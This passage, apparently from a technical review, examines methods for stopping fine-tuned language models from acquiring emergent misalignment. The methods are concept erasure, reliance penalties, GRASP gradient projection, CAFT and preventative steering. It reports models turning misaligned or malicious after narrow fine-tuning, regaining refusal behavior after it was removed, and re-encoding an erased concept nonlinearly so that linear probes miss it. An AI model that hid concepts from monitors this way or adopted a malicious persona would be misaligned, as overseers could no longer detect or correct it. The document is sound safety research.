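In a residual network, the gradient at the projection reaches every earlier layer through the residual stream. Fel and colleagues show that each layer gets the same push to write the concept along Pw, with the average gradient of the layers above in place of w. Only the last layer before the projection has an output matrix whose component along a is exactly frozen. Earlier layers can keep writing the concept along a, and a layer between them and the projection can then copy it to another direction. Layers after the projection can also write along a again, so keeping that direction empty requires erasure at every later layer, as in concept scrubbing.

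Real language models also recover removed behavior without restoring the removed weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, projecting a refusal direction out of the matrices that write to the residual stream. In two of the models, they only weakened the direction. On average, the rate at which the models refused harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. It rose back to 61% after all the weights were fine-tuned on general instruction data, about 0.1% of which consisted of refusals. Across all their runs, including those with models edited to answer briefly, fine-tuning restored an average of only 0.4% of the edit.

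The gradient could have rebuilt the deleted component in this experiment, so the frozen direction in the two-layer model can't explain the recovery here. Glass and colleagues suggest that the signal may have passed through circuits the models already had. Either way, a developer who checks only whether the edit is still in the weights would miss the behavior's return. The refusal rate stayed at 7% after reinforcement learning on data that opposed the edit more weakly. This is consistent with the rate of recovery depending on how strongly the error correlates with the concept, although the two training methods also differed in their data and settings.

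Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, saw a similar return of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad advice and penalized increases, relative to the original model, in a few sparse autoencoder features that controlled misalignment. Averaged over six subject areas, this reduced misalignment by 93% and the intended bad advice by only about 4%. Misalignment came back when they trained for much longer, and their evidence suggested that other features or layers had taken over the same role. Their method penalizes activations without deleting anything, so a concept can be re-encoded even without a hard projection.

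### Refitting the projection

The obvious remedy is to find the concept's new direction and project that out as well. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small residual network with one ReLU layer before the projection and one after it. Unlike the two-layer model, this network can compute nonlinear functions, because a ReLU layer sets negative values to zero. They recomputed the concept's direction every K steps. They measured how much of the concept's variance a linear probe could predict (R²), and how accurate the network was immediately after a fresh erasure of the current direction.

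| Interval between refits | Runs per setting | Linear probe R² | Accuracy after a fresh erasure | Best accuracy without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | 1 | 0.90–0.93 | about 0.50 | 0.652 |
| 10 steps or fewer | 1 | at most 0.014 | 0.80 | 0.652 |
| Never refitted | 5 | 1.00 | 0.57–0.60 | 0.608 |
| 20 steps | 5 | 0.12–0.27 | 0.79 | 0.608 |

With slow refitting in the one-run sweep, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the concept between refits. A fresh erasure removed this encoding, but accuracy then fell below what the network could have achieved without the concept, because the encoding shared its direction with core features. With fast refitting, the linear probe found almost nothing, but accuracy after a fresh erasure was 0.80, close to the best possible 0.806. The network was still using the concept in a form that the linear probe could not detect and the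 projection could not remove. A small neural network could read the concept from the same activations with an R² of 0.99.

The boundary between 10 and 20 steps is not reliable, because in the separate experiment with five runs, refitting every 20 steps also ended in the nonlinear encoding, after about 600 to 800 steps. Across both experiments, it seems that the linear encoding returns first and that continued refitting can eventually drive the concept into a nonlinear encoding.

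### The product code

The nonlinear form is approximately the product of the concept and a core feature. Suppose a ReLU unit receives a + b, where a comes from a core feature and b from the concept. Since ReLU(u) = (u + |u|)/2, the part of the unit's output that changes sign when b does is

½b + ½m, where m = ½(|a + b| − |a − b|)

The linear projection removes ½b and leaves m, which also equals ab/max(|a|, |b|). Its sign is the sign of ab, and its size is the smaller of |a| and |b|. For a = 3 and b = 1, m is 1, and for a = −3 and b = 1, it is −1. If positive and negative values of a are equally common, m averages to zero for each value of b. A linear probe therefore can't use m to predict the concept, for the same reason that no linear predictor could separate the four quadrants in the earlier example.

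A later layer that also receives *a* can undo the sign. When |*b*| is smaller than |*a*|, the concept is *m* times the sign of *a*. The code in Fel and colleagues' network, averaged over many units with different weights, was close to *s* times a linear function of the core features, divided by the length of the input. A fit of this form explained 92 to 94% of the code's variance.

Even before refitting, any ReLU layer that mixes the two inputs contains some of the code. After linear erasure, a small neural network could decode the concept from an untrained network with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95. In the experiment with five runs, refitting increased the code's size from 8–9% of the activation's to 27–29% and trained the layer above to decode it. This takes longer than linear re-encoding because the code doesn't lower the loss until a later layer can decode it. When Fel and colleagues removed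 the layer above, leaving a linear output, the network never learned to use the code. Each refit removed more of the core features, and accuracy fell to chance.

It isn't clear how often large models end up with such a code. Fel and colleagues also trained two language models against a probe for harmfulness that they refitted after every update. Afterward, a nonlinear probe's AUROC for detecting harmfulness was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a linear probe's, about the same gap as in a control run without the penalty.

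A nonlinear eraser could in principle also remove a product code. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains an encoder with a penalty on any statistical dependence between its output and the concept, while a decoder, given the concept separately, has to reconstruct the original activation. But the encoder is fitted to activations from a language model that has finished training, and a model that is still training can change its activations after the encoder is fitted.

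### Waterbirds: erasure compared with reliance penalties

Fel and colleagues tested the theory on Waterbirds, which consists of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In their version, all 2,066 training birds appeared on the matching background, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The test set showed each of 256 birds on both backgrounds. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. They estimated the background's direction by averaging the difference in activations between the land and water versions of 64 other birds' images.

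Erasure has been compared with reliance penalties, which add a term λE[ν²] to the loss. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ν measures how much the output f(z), computed from the activation z, depends on the concept direction v. In the simplest version, called Gradient, ν is the slope of the output along v, ∇f(z)·v. Gradient × Input multiplies this slope by z·v, the amount of the concept in the example. Shuffle swaps in the concept component of another example and measures the change in the output. If f is linear with weights w, each of these penalties is zero exactly when w·v = 0.

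When Fel and colleagues froze the image model DINOv2 and trained only the output layers, every penalty brought worst-group accuracy above 94%, and projection, LEACE and INLP did about as well. The methods' results differed only when they trained the whole model. Ordinary training reached 51.6% in that setting, while penalties at the last layer reached between 93% and 97.7%.

Those results depended on updating the direction. When Fel and colleagues kept the penalty on the original direction, accuracy improved, but the background's actual direction moved away from it, as the two-layer model predicts. When they recomputed the direction every 50 steps under Gradient × Input, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% and stayed there. When they recomputed it only every 5,000 steps, the output's dependence on the background grew back between updates.

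In the frozen model, the choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty. Gradient × Input reached about 90% when the direction was the difference in means, and about 80% when it was the weights of a logistic classifier trained on the same balanced images. Kumar and colleagues' theorem would lead us to expect this kind of error.

The background returned through nonlinear features after erasure at block 9, an intermediate layer. After LEACE, the original background direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a newly fitted linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. LEACE had made the means of the two backgrounds equal, but their activations still varied around that mean along different directions. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. These results show that information about the background survived in the covariance, but not that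 it took the exact form of the product code. The reliance penalties at the same layer achieved higher worst-group accuracy than the erasure methods, from 85.9% for Gradient × Input to 93.8% for Shuffle, and the original direction still detected the background with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

Fel and colleagues refitted LEACE at every step at the last layer and found that the background direction turned toward the direction that separated the birds. The cosine between the two rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2, and from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50, an older image model. At a cosine of 0.44, an orthogonal projection would remove 19% of the squared length of the bird direction. Repeated erasure can therefore create overlap that makes the next erasure remove more of the bird direction.

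Reliance penalties can remove information about the concept from the activations. Gradient × Input is small when the output ignores the concept or when the activation no longer contains it. In DINOv2, applying the Gradient × Input penalty at the last layer reduced the AUROC of newly fitted linear and nonlinear probes from 0.98 to 0.84, so some of the background information was lost. Blocking the gradient through the factor z·v prevents this, because training can then lower the penalty only by changing the slope.

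Reliance penalties also need a good estimate of the direction, which is unusually easy to get in Waterbirds because the experimenters could paste the same bird onto two backgrounds. Text is harder to match this way, since nobody can change only the malice in a passage. The penalties still reduced sycophancy in language models, where the direction came from less closely matched examples.

### What changes under gradient projection

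Fel and colleagues analyzed projected activations, but we can also use their two-layer network to see the effect of projecting only the activation gradient at z. Suppose a pretrained network encodes the concept without using it, so z = (c, s) and w = (1, 0), and the fine-tuning target is c + 2s. The error is again −2s. The table gives the weights after one step of size 0.1, with (0, 1) as the direction to remove.

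| Method | Column W_s | Output weights w | Output's dependence on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (0.2, 1) | (1, 0.2) | 0.4 |
| Activation erasure | (0.2, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.2 |
| Gradient projection at z | (0.2, 1) | (1, 0.2) | 0.4 |

Gradient projection makes no difference in this step. The output layer doesn't yet read from (0, 1), so the gradient it passes back has no component in that direction to remove. The output layer still receives s and learns to read it. From the second step on, the projection stops W from strengthening the old encoding, but the output weights can keep growing. Erasure also prevents the output layer from learning to read s, whereas gradient projection would prevent this only if the concept were also removed from the weight gradients of the layers above. This may be one reason why Nadaf's weight-gradient projection failed where erasure worked, although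 a real model has many more routes for learning the concept than this example does.

The overlap calculation carries over to gradient projection. If the wanted gradient lies along u and has a cosine of 0.6 with the removed direction, a step makes 64% of its usual progress along u. The component along the removed direction also stays frozen, but only plain gradient descent freezes it exactly. Most developers use AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight and can bring back some of what the projection removed. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured this leakage for their own weight-gradient projection in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means a weight change lies entirely along the removed pairing, the highest value at any of 196 LoRA sites was 0.061, compared with 0.976 in the ordinary run. Leakage through the optimizer is therefore a small problem compared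 with re-encoding.

However, the pressure to re-encode the concept comes from a different source in each method. Erasure removes information the network was using, which creates new error even on data the network already fitted. Switching on gradient projection doesn't change the predictions, so any pressure toward the concept has to come from the fine-tuning data. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found such pressure in language models when it measured the activation gradient along a persona vector for evil. Training was already pushing activations further in that direction. Adding the persona vector to the activations during training reversed the push, whereas gradient projection can only reduce it to zero where it is applied.

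The argument for the product code applies least to gradient projection. The network learned to rely on that code because refitting kept deleting the linear encoding. Gradient projection leaves the linear encoding in place, so training has little to gain from a nonlinear one. A linear probe should therefore still find the concept, but this doesn't show whether fine-tuning has taught the model to act on it.

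## Projecting weight gradients away from a direction found in a trial run

In the two-layer example, projecting the activation gradient still let the output weights learn to use the concept. Projecting the weight gradient of every trained matrix can prevent this, but it needs a direction for each matrix, and a large model has hundreds of matrices. GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns) gets these directions from a trial run, so nobody has to label the unwanted trait or even know what it is. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tune a model once without projection, find the strongest direction in each matrix's weight change, discard that model, and fine-tune again while projecting those directions out of the gradients.

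### Removing a correlation instead of a concept

The method relies on the earlier causal account of the insecure-code data, in which one instruction produced both the vulnerable code and the malicious manner. That instruction is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together even though neither causes the other. The training loss therefore cannot separate the task from the unwanted trait.

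To explain why the trait then appears on unrelated questions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues write the probability of an answer y to a prompt x as a sum over the personas p that the model might adopt:

P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) P(p | x)

In the original model, P(p | x) depends heavily on the prompt, so a security engineer is more likely on a security question and a teacher is more likely on a child's question. Training on thousands of examples from one persona makes that persona more likely on every prompt. Suppose a malicious persona gives harmful advice half the time and no other persona ever does. If fine-tuning raises its probability on a question about savings from 0.1% to 10%, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.05% to 5%, even though the model has learned nothing new about malicious people.

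On this account, the problem is the change in P(p | x), and the model should keep its concept of a malicious person, which it may need to write a villain's dialogue or explain how a phishing email works. GRASP is therefore designed to keep the model's use of the concept at its pretrained level, which may be above zero.

### The procedure

GRASP finds its directions with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of pairings σⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ. The uⱼ are orthogonal output directions and the vⱼ are orthogonal input directions, all of length 1. The strengths σⱼ, called singular values, are in decreasing order. The first pairing is the best approximation to the matrix that uses only one output direction and one input direction.

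1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA as usual, and save the final change ΔW to each matrix.
2. Compute the top pair u, v of each ΔW, and discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Return to the original model with fresh LoRA weights and train on the same data. At every step, subtract (uᵀGv)uvᵀ from each matrix's gradient G before the optimizer uses it.

The pairs stay fixed throughout the second run. The largest experiment used 448 pairs, one for each of seven matrices in each of 64 layers. Most of the added compute goes to the extra training run, because the projection itself takes little. The weight gradient G is a sum over tokens of output errors times inputs, so uᵀGv is the sum over tokens of (u·error)(v·input) and can be computed without the full matrix G.

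### Deriving the projection

The projection formula comes from a least-squares problem. Let h = uᵀWv, which measures how strongly W turns the input direction v into the output direction u. A change D to the matrix changes h by uᵀDv, so h stays fixed if uᵀDv = 0. Ordinary gradient descent would change W in proportion to G, and GRASP looks for the matrix D closest to G that keeps h fixed:

minimize ½‖D − G‖² subject to uᵀDv = 0

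Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Lagrangian is ½‖D − G‖² + λuᵀDv. Setting its derivative with respect to D to zero gives D = G − λuvᵀ. Substituting this into the constraint gives uᵀGv − λ(uᵀu)(vᵀv) = 0, and since u and v have length 1, λ = uᵀGv. The solution is therefore

D = G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ

For several constraints, the projection is I − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹J, where each row of J is the derivative of one constraint with respect to all the weights. GRASP has one constraint per weight matrix, and no two constraints share weights, so JJᵀ is the identity and the simple formula works for each weight matrix separately.

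This derivation treats W as the trainable matrix, but LoRA trains B and A. The gradient is GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A. Replacing G with D removes (uᵀGv)u(Av)ᵀ from B's gradient and (uᵀGv)(Bᵀu)vᵀ from A's. The change in BA can still have a component along uvᵀ, even under plain gradient descent, because AᵀA and BBᵀ mix directions. An exact first-order version would apply the general formula to the derivatives of uᵀBAv with respect to B and A. The small leakage that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured in the finished weight changes includes both this effect and the optimizer's.

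### The three assumptions

The trial run helps only if the top pairing corresponds to the unwanted trait. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this holds under three assumptions about one matrix. They write the gradient from training example i as the sum of a trait part and a task part.

The first assumption is that the trait part has the form αᵢu_Sv_Sᵀ for every example i. The input direction v_S and output direction u_S are the same for all examples, and only the strength αᵢ varies, which is always positive and averages α.

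The second is that the task is complex. The task part is an average μ_T plus independent noise of typical size τ. μ_T is spread about evenly over r_T pairings, so the strongest single task pairing has a strength of at most ‖μ_T‖/√r_T. Insecure coding plausibly fits because it includes SQL injection, buffer overflows, weak cryptography and many other flaws.

The third is that the pretrained model predicts the trait less well than the task, so α is much larger than both ‖μ_T‖ and τ/√N, where N is the number of examples. The task gradient should be small because the model can already do the task to some extent, but the model gives a low probability to this trait appearing with this task.

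The argument for this last assumption is incomplete. It relies on an upper bound on the gradient, equal to a constant times the square root of the mismatch between the model's predictions and the data. This bound implies that the task gradient is small when the mismatch is small, but not that the trait gradient is large when the mismatch is large.

### The identification bound

Suppose the trial run's weight change is proportional to the sum of the N example gradients. The average gradient is M = αu_Sv_Sᵀ + μ_T plus noise that shrinks as N grows. We ignore the noise and let m = ‖μ_T‖/√r_T be the most the task can contribute to any one pairing.

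The top singular value of M is the largest value that uᵀMv can take for unit vectors u and v. Trying u_S and v_S shows that it is at least α − m. For the actual top pair u₁, v₁, it is at most αc + m, where c = (u₁·u_S)(v₁·v_S) measures how well the top pair matches the trait. So αc + m ≥ α − m, and dividing by α gives

c ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖/(α√r_T)

If the task gradient is 0.2 times the size of the trait gradient and the task has rank 25, the bound is 1 − 2 × 0.2/5 = 0.92, apart from a noise term of order τ/(α√N). More data reduces only the noise term.

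The second theorem concerns what the projection removes in the second run. With the same numbers, the projection removes at most one of the 25 equal task pairings, or 4% of the task gradient's squared length. The proof also treats the remaining trait gradient as proportional to 1 − c, but the squared lengths of perpendicular components add, so with c = 0.92 the remainder would have √(1 − 0.92²) = 39% of the original length.

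The conclusion still follows from a stronger theorem in a later version of the paper. This theorem allows the trait to occupy k pairings instead of one and bounds the angles between the true and estimated directions. For k = 1 and the same numbers, the sine of each angle is at most 0.04/(1 − 0.04) = 0.042. This makes c at least 0.998, so the projection leaves at most 6% of the trait gradient's length. The theorem's third assumption is also weaker, since the trait only has to exceed the strongest single task pairing, not the whole task gradient.

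The result depends much more on whether real fine-tuning fits the assumptions than on the constants. A fine-tune takes hundreds of steps, and the gradients change as the model learns, so the final weight change ΔW is not a simple sum of the gradients at the start. Once the model has adopted the trait, the trait gradient shrinks, while the harder parts of the task may keep adding to ΔW.

### Evidence for the assumptions

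*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, gives the best evidence for the first assumption. Erasing one direction from the residual stream of a misaligned 14-billion-parameter model almost eliminated its misalignment. Erasing the same direction also worked in models fine-tuned on other datasets and with larger LoRA updates.

However, a single direction in activations doesn't imply a single direction in weight changes. When Soligo and colleagues caused misalignment with one rank-one LoRA update, the direction it learned had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction in the activations. In a model with nine such updates, they found that some carried the narrow behavior specific to the training data. In matrices with updates like these, GRASP would remove a task direction.

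Evidence for the third assumption is mixed. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and found smaller gradients during the safe phase. This is only weak evidence that the model assigns lower probability to bad advice than to safe advice, because the risky data had already changed the model before the safe phase began, and the size of the whole gradient reflects both the trait and the task.

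Nadaf measured something closer to the trait by computing, for several datasets, the cosine between the first optimizer step and the gradient that makes misaligned answers more likely, relative to aligned ones, on unrelated prompts. The cosine was 0.0194 for insecure code, 0.0179 for the same code presented as teaching material, and 0.0235 for harmless chat. The malicious framing increased the cosine for insecure code, but more than 90% of it was present without that framing. These cosines don't measure α directly, but they make it less plausible that the malicious persona dominates the gradient at the start of training.

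### When the task dominates the update

If the strongest task pairing is stronger than the trait, the top singular pair comes from the task, so GRASP blocks part of what the developer wants the model to learn and doesn't block the trait. For example, if the trait and the main task pairing are orthogonal, with strengths 1 and 3, the projection removes the task pairing completely and leaves the trait gradient unchanged. If both have strength 1, a small amount of noise determines which mixture of them is the top singular pair. Removing an even mixture halves progress along both.

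The singular values provide a partial check on the assumptions. If the assumptions hold, the k trait pairings should be much stronger than the rest, so the singular values should drop sharply after σₖ. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the k with the largest ratio σₖ/σₖ₊₁ and trusting it only if the drop recurs across many matrices, random splits of the data or nearby checkpoints. If there is no clear drop, their theorem gives no reason to expect the projection to work.

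In their two smaller experiments, the first pairing accounted for 60% and 63% of the variance in the weight changes. It was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times as strong as the second, and later singular values declined smoothly. So these updates have one dominant pairing, but the check cannot be used to determine what it represents. Any style or format common to the whole dataset could produce the same drop from the first pairing to the second.

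The second run provides a better test. If the misalignment disappears and the model still performs the task well, the blocked directions were probably not the main ones for the task. Finding the directions required no labels, but this test requires a measure of the unwanted trait, so someone has to know what to look for by then.

### Insecure code at 32 billion parameters

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues first tested GRASP on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with the 6,000 insecure-code examples. They sampled 100 answers to each of eight general questions. They also measured performance on the intended task by the percentage of vulnerable completions on 1,000 new coding prompts, which was 39.9% for the original model.

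The table gives two misalignment rates. The first uses the standard thresholds for alignment and coherence, while the second counts every answer with an alignment score below 30, including gibberish and code. The labeled direction is the difference between the mean activations of two groups of answers from the unprotected model, those a judge had rated misaligned and those it had rated aligned.

| Method | Misaligned, standard scoring | Misaligned, any answer | Insecure code |
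|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | not given | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | not given | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labeled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labeled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

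After three epochs (passes through the training data), GRASP had kept 97% of the unprotected model's improvement on the coding task, and none of the 800 sampled answers counted as misaligned. A true misalignment rate of up to about 0.4% could still produce no cases in a sample of that size.

GRASP reduced the figure in the second misalignment column from 59.1% to zero. Most of the unprotected model's low-scoring answers failed the standard scoring's filters because they were incoherent or consisted of code, and they did not show clear malice. The pairings GRASP blocked may therefore include a general habit of treating every prompt as a coding task, either along with a malicious persona or instead of one.

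The CAFT rows are Casademunt and colleagues' published results, not matched runs. An 18-fold reduction that ended at 0.5% would have started near 9%, more than twice the 4.0% in Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' unprotected run. The difference between 0.5% and zero is only about four answers in 800. GRASP's higher coding score could come from the method or from different training settings. This experiment has no run that erases GRASP's own directions from activations, so it can't show that projecting gradients works better than erasure at this scale.

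The training lengths are also unclear. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe the unprotected run as 750 steps, or about two epochs. But they list a batch size of 4 with gradients accumulated over 8 batches, which makes 32 examples per step and 24,000 in total, or four epochs. If those settings are right, the unprotected run used twice as many training examples as GRASP's two-epoch run, counting repeats.

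### The labeled direction

Gradient projection with the labeled direction left 0.6% of answers misaligned after one epoch, but 3.3% after two. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to encode the persona in new directions. A simpler possibility is that the model may not have learned enough after one epoch to become misaligned, since insecure coding also rose, from 78.8% after one epoch to 93.6% after two. The experiment doesn't include an unprotected one-epoch run, which would separate these explanations. After two epochs, the model's results under standard scoring were close to those of the unprotected model, which suggests that the projection had little effect.

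The fairest comparison is between runs that learned the task about equally well. The two-epoch model trained with the labeled direction wrote insecure code 93.6% of the time and gave about 26 misaligned answers in 800. The three-epoch GRASP model wrote insecure code 92.3% of the time and gave no misaligned answers. The difference in misaligned answers is too large to be chance in the sampling of answers, and it favors GRASP's directions.

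Labels may not be the disadvantage, because a difference of activation means is a single vector in the residual stream, whereas GRASP finds a separate input and output direction for every matrix. Five of the seven matrix types produce outputs outside the residual stream, such as the queries and keys that attention compares. A labeled method that also covered those matrices might last longer. CAFT also worked better when people chose the directions, so human judgment can be useful.

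### Bad medical advice at 1.5 billion parameters

The second experiment includes a closer comparison with erasure. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for one epoch on 7,049 conversations in which an assistant gives subtly wrong medical advice in a friendly, confident tone. The ability they wanted the model to learn is itself a kind of misbehavior, so they scored adherence from 0 to 5 by how closely its answers to new medical questions followed the instruction used to generate the data.

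The erasure runs used an output direction from the same unprotected fine-tune and erased it from activations in the ten layers where it best separated examples with and without the trait. One run erased it throughout training, as in CAFT. The other erased it only when the unprotected model was answering questions.

| Method | Misaligned, standard scoring | Misaligned, any answer | Adherence to medical task |
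|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.28 |
| Activation erasure during training | 1.3% | 1.1% | 2.85 |
| Activation erasure in use | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.28 |

GRASP reduced misalignment about fivefold and left adherence at the level of the unprotected model. Erasure during use reduced misalignment slightly more, but the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with 10 under GRASP, and engaged with only 33% of the medical questions. This fits the argument against deleting a concept the model needs.

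Erasure during training doesn't fit that argument so well. It halved misalignment and raised adherence to 2.85, the best score of any method. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say GRASP beats all the baselines at reducing misalignment while preserving the task, but a developer who cared more about the medical task would choose erasure during training. Its misalignment rate was 1.3%, compared with 0.5% for GRASP, but those are about ten and four answers in 800, so the difference could easily be chance.

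### Political drift

The datasets in the first two experiments were synthetic, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also ran one on posts written by people. They used 2,385 documents that GPT-4o had classified as right-leaning and 1,022 as neutral, all from a large collection of financial discussions on Reddit. They fine-tuned the same small model on this mixture for one epoch and asked it to continue 600 prompts about healthcare, immigration, gun control and other political topics.

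The judge scored each continuation 1 for a right-leaning framing, 0 for a left-leaning framing and 0.5 for a neutral or mixed framing. A separate score from 0 to 5 measured the financial substance of 150 answers about personal finance, regardless of tone or politics.

| Method | Political lean | Change from original | Financial substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.336 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Unprotected fine-tuning | 0.473 | +0.137 | 0.77 |
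| Activation erasure during training | 0.459 | +0.123 | 0.87 |
| Activation erasure in use | 0.416 | +0.080 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | +0.061 | 0.99 |

GRASP removed more than half of the rightward drift and had the best financial score among the fine-tuned models. It led erasure in use by 0.019 on political lean, a difference that sampling error alone could produce with 600 continuations per model.

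The experiment measures how much fine-tuning shifts the model's political leaning rather than its absolute bias. The judge rated the original model as left-leaning, and unprotected fine-tuning moved it closer to the balanced score of 0.5. A developer might still want to prevent this shift, since it has nothing to do with financial advice.

A bigger problem is that fine-tuning made the financial answers worse. The original model had the highest score for substance and no drift, so learning less from the Reddit data would improve both measures. GRASP undid 55% of the drift and 24% of the loss in substance, but these results could come from either selective removal or weaker learning. A useful control would be an unprotected model from earlier in training that had drifted as much as the GRASP model.

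It is also doubtful that the top pairing represented politics. The first assumption requires every example to have the trait, but 30% of the documents were politically neutral. All the documents did come from Reddit, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement in substance partly to the model picking up less of Reddit's casual style. GRASP may have blocked that style and, as a side effect, reduced the political drift.

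### Tests with other weight directions

No one seems to have independently replicated GRASP yet. The closest experiments are Nadaf's, on a 14-billion-parameter model, and their results were much weaker. Nadaf trained only the two types of matrices that write to the residual stream and filtered the gradient of B in each. Removing directions taken from activations left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the filter. The opposite filter, which kept only the part of the gradient along those directions, reduced misalignment to 11.5%, although the model also learned the narrow task less well. If weight changes caused misalignment mainly through those directions, the opposite filter should have preserved most of the misalignment.

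In another experiment, Nadaf took directions from weight changes, as GRASP does. Nadaf used eight output directions shared by the updates of three published models, which had been fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. In an unprotected run on a narrow dataset, these directions contained 17% of the squared size of the B matrices, about a hundred times as much as eight random directions would. Projecting them out of the gradient reduced this to 0.08%, so the constraint worked as intended. But misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, a difference within sampling error for about 700 answers per model. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of fixed answers, showed slightly more improvement than blocking random directions did.

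This experiment doesn't refute GRASP, because Nadaf used the same eight output directions in every layer and took them from the weight changes of three other models, whereas GRASP finds a separate pairing for each matrix in a trial run on the data at hand. But the experiment shows that a direction can be prominent in the weight changes of misaligned models without being necessary for misalignment. Running GRASP on Nadaf's model and data would show whether the more specific pairings explain the difference.

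Nadaf's experiment also provides evidence on whether gradient projection spares the concept. Using the same kind of probability measure, Nadaf tested how readily the models would produce villain dialogue, malware explanations and similar text on request. The score was 9.31 without the constraint, 3.50 with it, and 9.56 when Nadaf blocked random directions instead. Nadaf compared only fine-tuned models, not the original, so the projection may have either damaged an ability the model already had or prevented fine-tuning from making it more willing to write such text.

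## Projecting gradients at the activations: experiments that separate the two effects

GRASP and Nadaf's filters act on weight gradients, while Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) changes activations and gradients together. Neither approach shows how much of erasure's benefit comes from the gradient it blocks. Measuring that requires projecting the activation gradient while leaving the forward pass unchanged. Two groups have done this, with different results. Gradient projection alone gave most of CAFT's benefit in one of the models Casademunt and colleagues had used for CAFT, but it made almost no difference in a smaller model trained on malicious text.

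### Splitting erasure in two

CAFT projects a direction v out of both the activation h and the gradient that passes back through it. Casademunt and colleagues later built two variants, each with only one of these effects. The activations-only variant subtracts the component of h along v but treats it as a constant during backpropagation, so the gradient passes through unchanged. The gradients-only variant leaves h as it is and projects v out of the gradient. In the table, g is the gradient that arrives from the layers above.

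| Training run | Activation passed up | Gradient passed down |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | h | g |
| CAFT | h − (h·v)v | g − (g·v)v |
| Activations only | h − (h·v)v | g |
| Gradients only | h | g − (g·v)v |

The variants address the objection that setting a component to zero can push activations toward misalignment. If CAFT worked only because of that shift, the activations-only variant should do as well as CAFT.

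Casademunt and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, using the directions they had found by principal component analysis. In one model, the activations-only variant did almost as well as CAFT. In the other, it left misalignment about as high as ordinary fine-tuning did, while projecting only the gradients recovered most of CAFT's benefit. They concluded that either the shift in activations or the projection of gradients can dominate, but they didn't know what decides which one does.

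One possible reason is that the activations-only variant gives the earlier layers a misleading gradient. It trains them to change their output along v, but the next forward pass erases the change, so the loss stays the same and the gradient can keep pushing in the same direction. Suppose the loss would fall if the later layers received a component above zero, and each training step adds 0.01 to the component along v. After 300 steps the component has grown by 3 without affecting training. When the developer switches erasure off, the later layers receive all of it at once. If a component of zero already makes the model more misaligned than fits the training data, the same process pushes the component down, and the finished model ends up less misaligned.

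This is an inference, and in a real network the push would change as other weights learned. But it fits with what the commenter who raised the objection predicted would turn out to be true, that erasure was steering activations toward misalignment in the model where the activations-only variant worked.

### Persona vectors and preventative steering

*Shifting the Gradient*, by Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, tests gradient projection in more detail. The paper mainly studies two defenses that expose a model to an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the weights don't acquire it. Both help explain what happens when an experimenter changes the gradient directly.

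The experimenters first compute a persona vector. The model answers a set of questions twice, once when instructed to be an evil assistant and once when instructed to be a helpful one. A judge model scores each answer for evil from 0 to 100. The experimenters keep a pair only if the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50. At each layer, the persona vector is the average activation on the evil answers minus the average on the helpful ones.

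Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a multiple of this vector to the activations during fine-tuning but not afterward. Because the trait is already present in the activations, the weights need to change less to produce it. Grant and colleagues added twice the persona vector to every token's activation after the 20th of 28 transformer blocks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

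A short calculation shows how this can reverse the training signal. If ε is the multiple of v added at every token and g_t is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the activation at token t, the chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σ_t g_t·v

On evil text, adding a little of the vector lowers the loss because it brings the activations closer to a level of the trait that fits the text. The loss is lowest where the sum is zero, near ε = 0.75 in this model. Beyond that point, the activations contain too much of the trait to fit the text, and gradient descent pushes them back.

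Grant and colleagues measured the push as the average cosine between the persona vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move an activation. A positive value means a push toward the trait. The average was 0.0122 without a defense and −0.0214 with preventative steering at ε = 2. Steering with a random vector of the same length also created a push against that vector, but it didn't reverse the push along the persona vector.

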